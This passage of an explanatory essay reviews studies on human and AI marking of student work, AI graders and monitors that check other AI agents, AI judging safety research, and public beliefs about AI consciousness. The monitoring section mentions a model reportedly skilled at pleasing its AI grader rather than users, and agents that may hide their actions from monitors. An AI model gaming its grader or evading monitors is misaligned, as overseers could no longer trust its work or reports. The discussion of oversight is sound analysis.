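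Beliefs about what machines lack don't easily explain this pattern, because whether a machine can appreciate an argument doesn't depend on the grade a student received. Self-interest explains it better. A student who distrusts professors and has just done badly has good reason to want another marker, while one who has done well has no reason to risk a change.

A German field experiment suggests that the result can matter more than who decides. Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 students in 39 university courses who were assigned presentation or project topics. Lecturers told some courses that an AI had allocated the topics and others that the lecturer had, though the process was the same. Students rated the allocation about equally fair and trustworthy either way. Their ratings were related to how much they liked the topic they got.

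Esch and colleagues planned to collect data until the Bayes factor reached 3, meaning that the data were at least three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. This took four semesters, and the evidence favoured no difference, whereas most null results only show that a study failed to find one. But matching people to topics is close to a sorting problem and doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of a student's work.

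### What students say the machine misses

Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026), in *Humanizing AI Grading*, asked 27 students to compare two sets of marks on their own programming project, one from a teaching assistant and a later one from ChatGPT using the same rubric. The students rated the AI's marking 4.2 out of 5 for fairness, but 60% thought the teaching assistant had been fairer, even though the AI had tended to give higher marks.

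Other considerations outweighed self-interest, at least among 16 or so students. One preferred the teaching assistants "because they understand my effort and improvement". Another said the assistants knew about requirements that weren't in the rubric. Others complained that the AI had marked their work incorrectly. One group reported 29 marks out of 68 after the AI marked features as missing that they were confident they had included.

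Effort and improvement aren't visible in the project, so it is odd to fault an AI for missing them. A human who marks anonymous scripts can't see them either. These students value a marker who knows them, as a teaching assistant does after a term in the same classroom. An AI with access to a student's earlier drafts might gain some of that knowledge.

Other students would object to AI marking however accurate it became. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on marking at three British universities in 2026, describes focus groups in which some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. Staff and students spoke of assessment as part of a social contract, in which students do the work and academics read it. On this view, marking shows students that somebody has paid attention to their work, so AI marking would break the contract even if the mark were exactly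 right.

Students can't see a marker's attention in the feedback itself. OPRAISE's participants found it hard to tell human comments from AI comments of the same length. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports a randomised study in which students found feedback about equally useful whether or not graders had help from AI. In interviews, students generally couldn't tell which feedback had involved AI, and its involvement didn't seem to have lowered their trust. All nine interviewees still wanted a human in the process. One gave the reason that language models "make mistakes, and sometimes they hallucinate", which is a concern about accuracy rather than a wish for a person's attention.

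### Telling students how the marker works

If mistaken beliefs about AI markers are the problem, explaining how the markers work should help. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) started from earlier research showing that students have inaccurate folk theories of automatic markers. Students thought, for example, that the software only looked for keywords, that its developers hadn't used real students' answers, and that it marked more answers wrong than a human would.

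The experiment took place in an introductory computer science course in the United States, where GPT-4 marked students' plain-English descriptions of short pieces of code. The 74 students in the control group knew only that an AI was marking. The other 81 read that the marker was about as accurate as a human, looked at overall meaning and sometimes made mistakes. They also saw its accuracy record beside each question and had to pass a quiz on all this information.

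| Statement, from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree) | Explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The marking was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| I would like this marker to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| I would rather wait a week for human feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The explanation made the marker seem more accurate but no more welcome in an exam. It would be easy to conclude that doubts about accuracy aren't the real objection, but the study is too small for that. The gain in perceived accuracy was about 0.36 standard deviations. With an average of about 77 people per group, the rule of thumb used earlier (16 ÷ *d*²) puts the smallest effect the study could reliably detect at

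√(16 ÷ 77) ≈ 0.46.

So even if willingness had risen by as much as perceived accuracy did, the researchers would probably have missed it. The accuracy result is also uncertain, because they compared the groups on nine questions. If there were no real differences between the groups, nine independent tests would still find at least one statistically significant difference 37% of the time.

Both groups were fairly happy to have this AI mark their exams, in contrast to the strong rejection in the Melbourne study. Orgill and colleagues point out that their task was simple, and that these students already had automatic marking in the course and could appeal to staff. Many people's objection to machine marking may depend on whether they can get a bad mark changed.

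The most common complaint in both groups was that the marker was too strict. More than a quarter of those who described a bad experience mentioned it, and the explanation made little difference. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same complaint about partial credit in calculus courses in California, although the system used there marks each answer against two rubrics and keeps the higher score. Of 301 students surveyed, about 60% thought the AI's feedback was accurate and more than three quarters were open to AI, but just over half still preferred a teaching assistant.

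*AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes secondary school students who challenged the AI's scores with their teachers, especially when kind comments came with a low mark, and teachers who stepped in to explain. One teacher in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) compared the AI to a new teaching assistant and said, "I still review and make final grading decisions".

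### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested that promise in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a subject they taught, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, and it came from either a colleague or an AI system, chosen at random.

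Finding the right mark took no special insight. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, and each was worth two points. In the harsh version four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the generous version only one was, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far off it was:

error = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

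A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was off by 3 points in both versions. In the version where the 5 was too harsh, a teacher who raised it to 7 was off by 1. The last two columns below show roughly what share of the 3-point error teachers removed, calculated from the average errors.

| Suggested 5 was | Fair mark | Error, colleague | Error, AI | Removed, colleague | Removed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
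| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 54% | 47% |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 36% | 40% |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers left more of the mistake in place if they thought it came from an AI. The difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as teachers' subjects, counties and ages. The margin of error on that figure runs from about 7% to 36%. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

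When the suggested mark was too generous, the AI label made no reliable difference. The margin of error is wide enough that an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, in either direction, can't be ruled out. However, a separate test on both versions together confirmed that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

Goulas and colleagues stress the AI label, but their table shows a more worrying result for anyone relying on human checks. Even with the answer key, teachers on average corrected only about half of the error when a colleague's suggested mark was too low, and even less when it was too high. Part of the remaining error may be kindness, such as a point or two for trying. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so it isn't clear how much of that error came from the suggested 5. The teachers also had little at stake, since no real student would receive the grade.

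### Why they left the harsh mark alone

On a scale from −5 to 5, teachers gave an average rating of 0.03 when asked whether AI can grade fairly, and −1.03 for their willingness to let it grade. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says the biggest surprise was that what teachers said about AI did not match what they did with its marks.

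Goulas and colleagues explain the harsh result with a mediation analysis. After giving their mark, teachers rated the source of the suggested 5 on ability, responsibility, fairness and intent, and on how well they understood its reasoning. Perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect of the AI label and perceived responsibility for 47%; the two overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The researchers conclude that teachers let the low mark stand because a strict machine seemed competent and accountable.

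The article's figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that perceived competence explains teachers' deference to AI. That explanation requires the AI label to have raised the ability rating, but the article reports that teachers rated the human's ability higher in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. If the label lowered the rating, the indirect effect in the mediation analysis is positive only if teachers who rated the source's ability higher left less of its mistake uncorrected, which would be the opposite of deferring to competence.

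The results also cast doubt on the idea that harshness made the AI look clever. Teachers' ratings of the colleague differed between the harsh and generous versions, but their ratings of the AI did not. Goulas and colleagues infer that teachers see algorithms as fixed and rule-bound, in which case a strict mark shouldn't have improved the AI's reputation. Because teachers gave the ratings after grading, some may have been justifying a mark they had already given.

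### Could a belief in machine objectivity explain both?

Students ask for human markers because they think humans notice things that AI misses, and the Greek teachers said much the same about themselves. Three quarters of the teachers who wrote down a reservation about AI marking said it can't account for individual circumstances such as illness, learning difficulties or family trouble. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. But teachers were less inclined to step in when they saw a harsh mark from an AI.

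The belief that machines are objective and apply the same rule to everyone might explain both attitudes. A student who believes this would expect an AI marker to be consistent but unable to recognise effort, and would want a person to be involved as well. A teacher who believes it might attribute a colleague's low mark to a bad mood but accept an AI's low mark as a measure of the work.

The explanation works quite well for students. It accounts for why they prefer the hybrid even to a human alone and why they value reliability. It also fits OPRAISE's finding that people tolerate variation between human markers but find it less acceptable in AI. Esch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students saw algorithmic admissions as fairer and less biased than a human committee.

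For teachers it mostly fails. If a machine's mark is a measurement, a generous mark is as much a measurement as a harsh one, and teachers should have deferred to both. Nor does it help to add that machines are strict, as many students believe. Someone who expects a machine to mark two points too low should add two points to its marks, and should be especially impressed when it is generous. The pattern by subject points the wrong way as well. One teacher wrote that AI "is fair and accurate in science subjects" but only a help in the humanities, and a belief in objectivity should indeed be strongest where answers are right or wrong. But it was humanities teachers who deferred to the harsh AI, by 0.53 points, while science and mathematics teachers showed no clear effect. (So did younger teachers and those more confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.)

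A narrower belief, which people may hold, is that a machine can't hold a grudge. This would better explain why only harsh marks showed a difference. If a colleague gives 5 for work worth 8, the colleague might be treating the student unjustly, and a teacher may feel bound to correct the mark. The same 5 from a machine looks like nobody's fault. A generous mark wrongs no one in particular, so its source matters less. The evidence for this explanation is thin, though, since teachers' ratings of the marker's intent did not account for a significant part of the difference for harsh marks.

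The exercise also gave teachers only a list of right and wrong answers, with no sign of illness or family trouble for them to notice. A teacher who is careless with a sum might still be good at seeing that a student is struggling, so the results don't refute what teachers and students say humans are needed for. They do cast doubt on the other reason students want a human, which is to catch the machine's mistakes.

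### Which students a check would help

AI markers make smaller versions of both mistakes that Goulas and colleagues invented. OPRAISE compared three leading models from early 2026 with human markers of psychology exams and found that the AI marks clustered towards the middle. Every model gave several points less to essays that humans marked at 75, and several points more to essays they marked at 50. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found the same clustering in essay scoring and warns that it leads to misjudging the strongest and weakest writers.

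So the best students are likely to get harsh marks from an AI. Teachers in Greece were slower to correct a harsh mark from an AI than one from a colleague, and a checker who behaved as they did would restore less of what a strong student had lost to an AI's mistake. The public might never notice, since in the court experiments a judge's brief review reassured people as much as a thorough one.

Experts don't always defer to AI, however. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The teachers erred in the opposite direction, but in both cases, putting an expert and an AI together did not reliably produce the better of their two judgements.

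One remedy is the arrangement OPRAISE describes, in which a human and an AI mark the same work independently and a large difference triggers a review. The teacher reads the essay before seeing the AI's mark, so that mark can't influence the teacher's, and the student gets the human reader that the focus groups asked for. But the teacher still has to mark everything. Even checking AI marks takes time. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that British universities in a large trial, which had to keep a human overseeing all AI marking, found that it may not save academics any time in the long run.

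## AI systems checking other AI systems

Checking AI's work takes time, as the British universities found. AI developers' models write more text and take more actions than any staff could review, so developers often have one AI check another.

An AI grader reads a model's answers and labels or scores them. An AI monitor watches an agent, a model that acts on its own by running code or sending emails, and flags actions that look wrong. Developers also use AI to build tests for other models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments.

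### How well AI graders and monitors work

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), an AI judge labelled about 2.45 million responses by how a model handled a request, for example by complying or refusing. At one response a minute, a person would need about 41,000 hours to do the same, or 20 years of full-time work. As a check, one human rater labelled 105 of the responses. The AI judge agreed on 67 of the 74 that the rater labelled as compliance, refusal or clarification, but on only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help". The judge also labelled every response under three different prompts and gave the same label each time for 75% of them, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

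Some of the errors AI judges make come from vague questions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compared the labels of two AI judges with 320 human labels, and each judge matched about 82% of them. Both did worst on the type of label where two human annotators also agreed least.

A more serious worry is that the checker and the model it checks may make the same mistakes. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human and AI raters sorted 90 items from an astronomy pilot into categories. Their agreement was measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.17 between the two human raters and 0.60 between two leading AI models from different companies. Every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a human.

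Agreement among models may mean that they see something people miss, or that they share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful mistakes and a second model, as checker, normally misses 10% of mistakes. If its misses have nothing to do with the agent's, 10 get through. If 50 of the mistakes come from a blind spot that both models have, the checker misses all of those and 10% of the rest:

50 + (0.1 × 50) = 55.

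A model can also learn to get high ratings from its grader. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of OpenAI's newest model, describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

Developers can keep people involved by having the monitor pass suspicious actions to a human. Take an invented agent that performs a million actions, 100 of them harmful. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 1% of the others:

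90 + (0.01 × 999,900) ≈ 10,089.

People then review about 10,000 actions instead of a million, but only one flagged action in 112 is harmful, so reviewers may grow careless. Ten harmful actions never reach them. This resembles a hybrid procedure, except that the AI also decides which cases the human sees. The human check may also be weak, since the Greek teachers left much of a wrong mark in place.

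### What the nearest surveys asked

It is harder to say whether the public accepts AI systems checking other AI systems. The closest surveys asked either about AI that makes decisions about people or about human control of AI in general, so they provide only indirect evidence.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July and August 2026 survey that asked 5,154 US adults what role, if any, AI should have in five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist but not make the final call, compared with 26% for parole. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final call without human supervision in any of the five, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all, depending on the decision. Respondents averaged 48% when judging whether 12 statements about AI were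 accurate, about what guessing would produce. Few of them were likely thinking of AI graders or monitors when they answered.

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, measured how much people wanted human control over decisions before and after ChatGPT appeared. They surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Respondents chose the "optimal way" to make each of seven decisions, including whether to release a prisoner based on criminal history, behaviour in prison and other data.

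| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can decide independently and automatically | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| An AI can decide, but a human should always check and intervene if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human should decide, with advice from an AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Only a human should decide, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| I don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

In 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted only a human to make the highest-stakes decisions, such as prisoner release. That share had risen over the 17 months between the two surveys, which fits the idea that people insist on humans more as machines improve. But the surveys questioned different people, and much else happened in that time, so they can't show that ChatGPT caused the increase.

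In every answer option that includes a check, a human does the checking. A respondent who would accept an AI decision reviewed by a second AI had to choose "independently and automatically" or misreport their view. The low support for that answer is therefore little evidence of what people think about AI checkers.

Without AI, a parole board still makes the parole decision, but nobody looks at most of an AI agent's million actions. So a person could want humans alone to decide on parole and still welcome AI monitors as an extra safeguard.

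Acceptance also depends on what the AI judges. Complaints that machines lack compassion or overlook the individual mostly don't apply when an AI checks an agent's computer code, because code has no personal history and can't feel remorse as a prisoner might. On the folk theory, people should therefore mind AI checkers less than AI parole boards. Worries about accountability and the companies would remain, especially when a developer uses one of its own models to check another.

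One task in the Swiss survey, spotting fake news on a social network, resembles monitoring because in both, software has to search more material than people could read. Baumann and colleagues report that around 40% of respondents found AI entirely acceptable for this task, and acceptance was much higher than for prisoner release. But the share who found it not acceptable at all grew between the two waves.

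Polls on human control of AI in general find very large majorities in favor of it. Verasight surveyed 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025 for *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*. Asked "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?", 85% expressed concern about "loss of human oversight in AI use". That includes 58% who were very or extremely concerned and 27% who were only "somewhat concerned". The scale had just one answer for people who weren't worried.

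The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. People tend to say yes to agree-or-disagree statements, and an off switch sounds as if it has no drawbacks, so the figure probably overstates how much people would give up to have one.

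Neither poll separates supporters of AI checkers from opponents. People could see an AI monitor as a loss of human oversight, or as the only way to notice in time that they should press the switch.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 Americans who had used AI about handing everyday tasks to agents. Answering in their own words, many were happy for an agent to do most of a task as long as a human kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. An AI monitor that reports to a person might satisfy them, though they were thinking about their own travel bookings and finances, which they could check themselves.

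### An overseer that reasons like a person

If people do want a human overseer, is it because they want a human's way of thinking? Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested a related preference by asking 150 Americans to choose among three imaginary AI systems:

- Process-Hidden AI cannot accurately explain how it reached its decision.
- Machine-Reasoning AI explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign and differs greatly from the user's own.
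- Human-Reasoning AI explains itself accurately and approaches a problem as a thoughtful, informed person would.

Assuming all three systems were equally accurate, participants chose which one they would rather rely on for each of 16 uses. A statistically clear majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five of them, including bail or parole decisions, advice on a moral dilemma, allocating scarce medical treatment and choosing military targets. People preferred Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, analysing investment risk and flagging possible credit card fraud. For weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, they preferred the system that couldn't explain itself.

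Of the 16 tasks, flagging card fraud is the most similar to monitoring AI agents. In both, software searches a stream of events for the few that look wrong, and people seem content to let it do this in its own way. But an agent may have reasons to hide what it is doing, and judging whether it intends harm is more like deciding on bail than spotting an odd payment. People's view of AI monitors may depend on which comparison comes to mind.

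Keswani and colleagues also asked how strongly various qualities affect trust in an AI, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 5 (very strong). The table shows how much each rating rose from low-stakes to high-stakes uses.

| Quality | Rise |
|---|---|
| Gives a clear explanation that is easy to understand | 0.80 |
| Corrects errors and biases the user would be prone to | 0.76 |
| Is accurate and reliable | 0.65 |
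| Lets the user adjust its strategy | 0.55 |
| Decides much as the user would, given enough time and information | 0.37 |

Human-like reasoning matters more when the stakes are high, but the increase is the smallest of the five, about half the increase for correcting human mistakes. People seem to want an overseer whose reasoning they can follow but which doesn't make the errors they would. This is different from wanting one with feelings or a conscience, although some participants named empathy and compassion when they described where they would want Human-Reasoning AI.

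The wording may have made participants more likely to choose Human-Reasoning AI, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. All three systems were also machines, so participants who chose the human-like one accepted, at least for the survey, that a machine can reason like a person. Their answers therefore support the first step of the folk argument, that judging some matters takes a human way of thinking, but not the second, that machines can't acquire it.

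### Judging safety research

Researchers can also measure how well AI does one kind of checking that seems to need human judgement. Developers want AI to help with safety research because human researchers' time limits progress, as Anthropic explains. Some of this research can be scored objectively, which makes it comparatively safe to automate. But when people have to judge the results themselves, they could miss the AI's errors.

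Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI can judge proposals for safety research. They built the test in four steps:

1. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions.
2. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
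4. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear.

This left 92 pairs. An AI's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the proposal that the researcher preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest model scored about 41%. Guessing would score 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other safety researchers would match the researcher's preference on 77% of pairs.

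The visible gap probably understates the real one, because the researchers' own choices contain mistakes. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each researcher picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.87. A model that picks the better proposal with probability *q* matches a researcher's choice in

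0.87*q* + 0.13(1 − *q*)

of cases. Setting this to 0.60 gives *q* ≈ 0.64. On these assumptions the researchers are right 87% of the time and Fable 5 only 64%.

That is a good reason not to let today's models decide alone which safety research to pursue. They are also inconsistent, since swapping the order of the two proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance at judging research. The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score could be off by about 10 points either way, which makes the test a poor guide to which model is better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) looked at proposing research rather than judging it, and found that newer models did not close the gap with human researchers.

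The 77% figure makes the human faculty look more impressive than it is. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among the choices they felt strongly about after talking, and rose again when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with a wide gap in scores, so the test covers cases where experts have a clear opinion. The researchers also had only 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A reader who commented on *TASTE* thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

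In 17% of the researchers' disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More often they disagreed about how well a technique would work or how to weigh a proposal's importance against its difficulty, questions that are closer to what people mean by judgement.

Some of Fable 5's errors also look correctable. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score of 60%, it was right on about 51 of those pairs but only about 4 of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, although their instructions told them not to. They did 17 points better on these pairs when Baig and colleagues removed the question. More computing effort also raised Fable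 5's overall score from 48% to 60%.

If the gap came from a faculty that machines could never acquire, a shorter prompt and more time to think should not narrow it. Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap.

Another limit of the test is that it counts agreement with researchers as success. An AI with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them, so no score could show that a machine had surpassed people. A fairer comparison would be to carry out the proposals that researchers and models disagree about and see which produce useful results, though that would take years, and some of the value of safety research may never be measurable.

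Low scores on a single 92-question test would be only a small start towards showing that human judgement is irreplaceable, because that is a claim about every future machine. The evidence would need to include successive generations of models failing a larger test despite serious attempts to train them for it.

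## Whether AI could be conscious or have moral status

The claim that no AI will ever be conscious, meaning capable of subjective experience, is also a claim about every future machine. Someone can be certain of it and still expect AI to judge research better than any scientist. The folk argument against AI judges relies on such a claim whenever the missing faculty is compassion or remorse. The claim also affects whether people grant AI moral status, because they tend to grant it to beings they think can feel.

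Ladak and Caviola, in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, ran one main experiment and four supplementary ones, with 3,455 participants in total. Participants imagined interacting with future AI systems that were indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and function. On average, they thought even the most advanced systems were about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee or a human.

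Low ratings for HealthComp or ChatGPT could reflect the shortcomings of those particular machines. But the machines in this study had no visible shortcomings, and the average rating was still close to the bottom. Better performance alone is therefore unlikely to convince most people that a machine is conscious, or to satisfy those who object to an AI judge because it can't feel.

People rated a system as more conscious when experts vouched for it, when they formed an emotional connection with it, when it had a physical body, and when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. Ratings rose most for an AI that had started as a human and gradually become a machine while keeping its memories and other psychological traits.

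If people thought that only living tissue could be conscious, they should see a machine that used to be a person as no more conscious than any other machine. Many apparently think a machine could inherit consciousness from a human but not develop it independently. They may also have been reluctant to say that the person had ceased to exist at some point in the change.

The averages hide a lot of disagreement. Many participants gave the more advanced systems very low ratings, while others gave them very high ones. Suppose 85% of people rate a system at 3 out of 100 and 15% rate it at 80. The average is

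(0.85 × 3) + (0.15 × 80) ≈ 15,

although nobody chose a number near 15. Ladak and Caviola expect public opinion to diverge sharply as AI becomes more humanlike.

### Do people doubt that AI can feel, or that it would matter?

Someone who gives an AI no moral status may believe that it can't feel, or that a machine wouldn't matter even if it could feel. Evidence about consciousness could change the first view but not the second.

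In one experiment, GPT-4o tried to persuade participants that harming a hypothetical digital human would be as wrong as harming a biological one. Before the conversation, participants valued digital humans much less than chimpanzees. They may have doubted that a digital human would feel anything, or thought that its feelings would count for less, and it is hard to tell these views apart.

A survey can separate beliefs about whether AI is conscious from beliefs about its moral status by asking people to assume that an AI does feel. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues did this for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), surveying 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The researchers had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents said whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for the groups' own sake. The table shows the shares who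 agreed somewhat or strongly.

| Group | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| Businesses and organisations | 49% | 47% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

Among the public, assuming that the AI had subjective experience nearly doubled support for protecting it, from 22% to 43%. If doubts about feeling were the only obstacle, support should have come close to the 91% for animals. Instead it closed only

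(43 − 22) ÷ (91 − 22) ≈ 30%

of that distance. So a good deal of the reluctance seems to be about worth.

That may be too quick. People can picture a suffering dog more easily than a suffering program, so some respondents may have kept doubting that the AI could feel. Others may have believed it could feel but not wanted to protect it because they saw it as a threat. In the same survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

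In a survey of the public, the median respondent would need to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration, and a quarter of respondents would do so at 40% confidence or less.

### Why other surveys find more believers

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey began asking Americans about sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, in 2021. That year, 18% of respondents thought sentient AI already existed. Asked whether it was possible at all, 35% said yes, 24% said no and 42% were unsure.

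In *2025 End of Year Summary*, Pauketat (2026) describes perceptions of mind in AI and moral concern for it as surprisingly high in 2021 and significantly higher in 2023. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect and 38% supported legal rights for it.

However, the share of people who believe sentient AI already exists did not keep rising. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 17% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults believed this in late 2024, almost the same share as in 2021. Chatbots became far more fluent over that period, so fluency alone does not seem to have persuaded many more people.

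Clara Colombatto, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, says that for most of the general public, AI consciousness is "already a reality". This is much wider belief than an average rating near an ant's suggests, but several differences between the studies help explain the gap.

Estimates of how many people believe AI is conscious depend partly on what counts as believing. Someone who rates ChatGPT 5 out of 100 for consciousness has attributed some consciousness to it, so a researcher who counts every rating above zero will class this person as a believer. A researcher who averages the ratings will treat the same person as a sceptic.

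Survey answers about AI sentience also depend on what people mean by the word. In pilot studies for *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, participants associated sentience with feeling, but also with thinking, awareness, free will and humanlike intelligence. A respondent who says that sentient AI exists may only mean that some AI is intelligent.

The results also depend on the sample. Pauketat and her colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, and only 11% thought sentient AI existed. The Prolific users had more experience with AI and expressed less moral concern for it. Their experience can't explain their lower concern, because exposure to AI is associated with more concern. Demographics and experience together accounted for only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. Dreksler and colleagues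 also recruited their public sample through Prolific, so they may have underestimated how many Americans would protect a sentient AI.

Finally, expecting that some AI will be conscious one day is easier than calling a particular one conscious. Dreksler and colleagues asked half of their respondents to estimate the chance that at least one AI system with subjective experience would exist by a given date. These are the median answers, along with the full sample's estimate of the chance that no such system will ever exist.

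| Chance that AI with subjective experience exists | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

A 60% forecast for 2100 covers every machine anyone might build in 76 years, including copies of human brains. It can also mean "I don't know". Someone can give that forecast and still think that a lifelike robot in a story probably isn't conscious. Even for 2100, the typical forecast is below the 67% confidence that the typical respondent would need, and respondents would presumably be less confident about any particular system.

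Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that researchers can't currently determine whether AI can be conscious, because no scientific theory of consciousness is universally accepted. Researchers can, however, study what people believe about it.

If experts reach a view, the public may follow it. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 78% of the public called the opinions of technical AI experts very or extremely important for deciding whether an AI has subjective experience. The AI's own statements about its experience were that important to 48% of the public, compared with 34% of AI researchers. A company that trained its chatbot to claim or deny feelings could therefore affect many people's opinions.

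### Which signs of a mind count

People can't directly observe another being's experience, so they infer it from behaviour or from what the being is made of. In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues studied which signs people use. To avoid preconceptions about real animals or AI systems, they told 652 adults about imaginary aliens on a distant planet.

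In the second and third experiments, participants read about pairs of alien species that differed in one way. For example, only one species could distinguish very similar shades of red. Participants then chose which of two groups to save from a fire. They also rated how conscious each species was.

The group with the special feature always had ten aliens. The other group started with ten as well. Whenever a participant saved the aliens with the feature, the next participant saw one more alien in the other group, and whenever a participant saved the other group, the next saw one fewer. After enough participants, the number hovers around the point where people find the two groups equally worth saving. If it hovers around 15, an alien with the feature is worth

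15 ÷ 10 = 1.5

aliens without it. These were the averages in the second experiment, which had 212 participants.

| Feature | Aliens without it that equal ten with it |
|---|---|
| Tells very similar colours apart | 16.2 |
| Links a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Notices a speck on its forehead in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Has DNA built from the same bases as ours | 12.2 |
| Has a left and a right eye, not an upper and a lower one | 11.1 |
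| Has red blood, not yellow | 10.9 |
| Has two limbs, not five | 10.1 |
| Hides after stealing food | 9.7 |

Numbers just above 10 may only reflect how people break ties between groups of the same size. The larger effects are more meaningful. A preregistered third experiment with 390 people again found that every feature except hiding and the number of limbs raised the aliens' value.

Hiding after theft made aliens seem more conscious, by about 8 points out of 100, but gave them no extra protection. An alien that hides seems to know that others would disapprove of what it did, which is closer to what a judge needs than good colour vision is, yet good colour vision raised an alien's moral status much more. The comparison is imperfect, though, because hiding also makes a thief look sly.

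Cameras can also distinguish similar shades of red, but people don't treat that as a reason to rescue a camera from a fire. Participants presumably took colour vision as a sign of experience because they already assumed that the aliens were alive. The species in that experiment received an average consciousness rating of about 72 out of 100, whereas Ladak and Caviola's participants put AI systems that behaved exactly like humans near the level of an ant. The scales may not be comparable, but people seem much more reluctant to attribute consciousness to machines than to unfamiliar living things.

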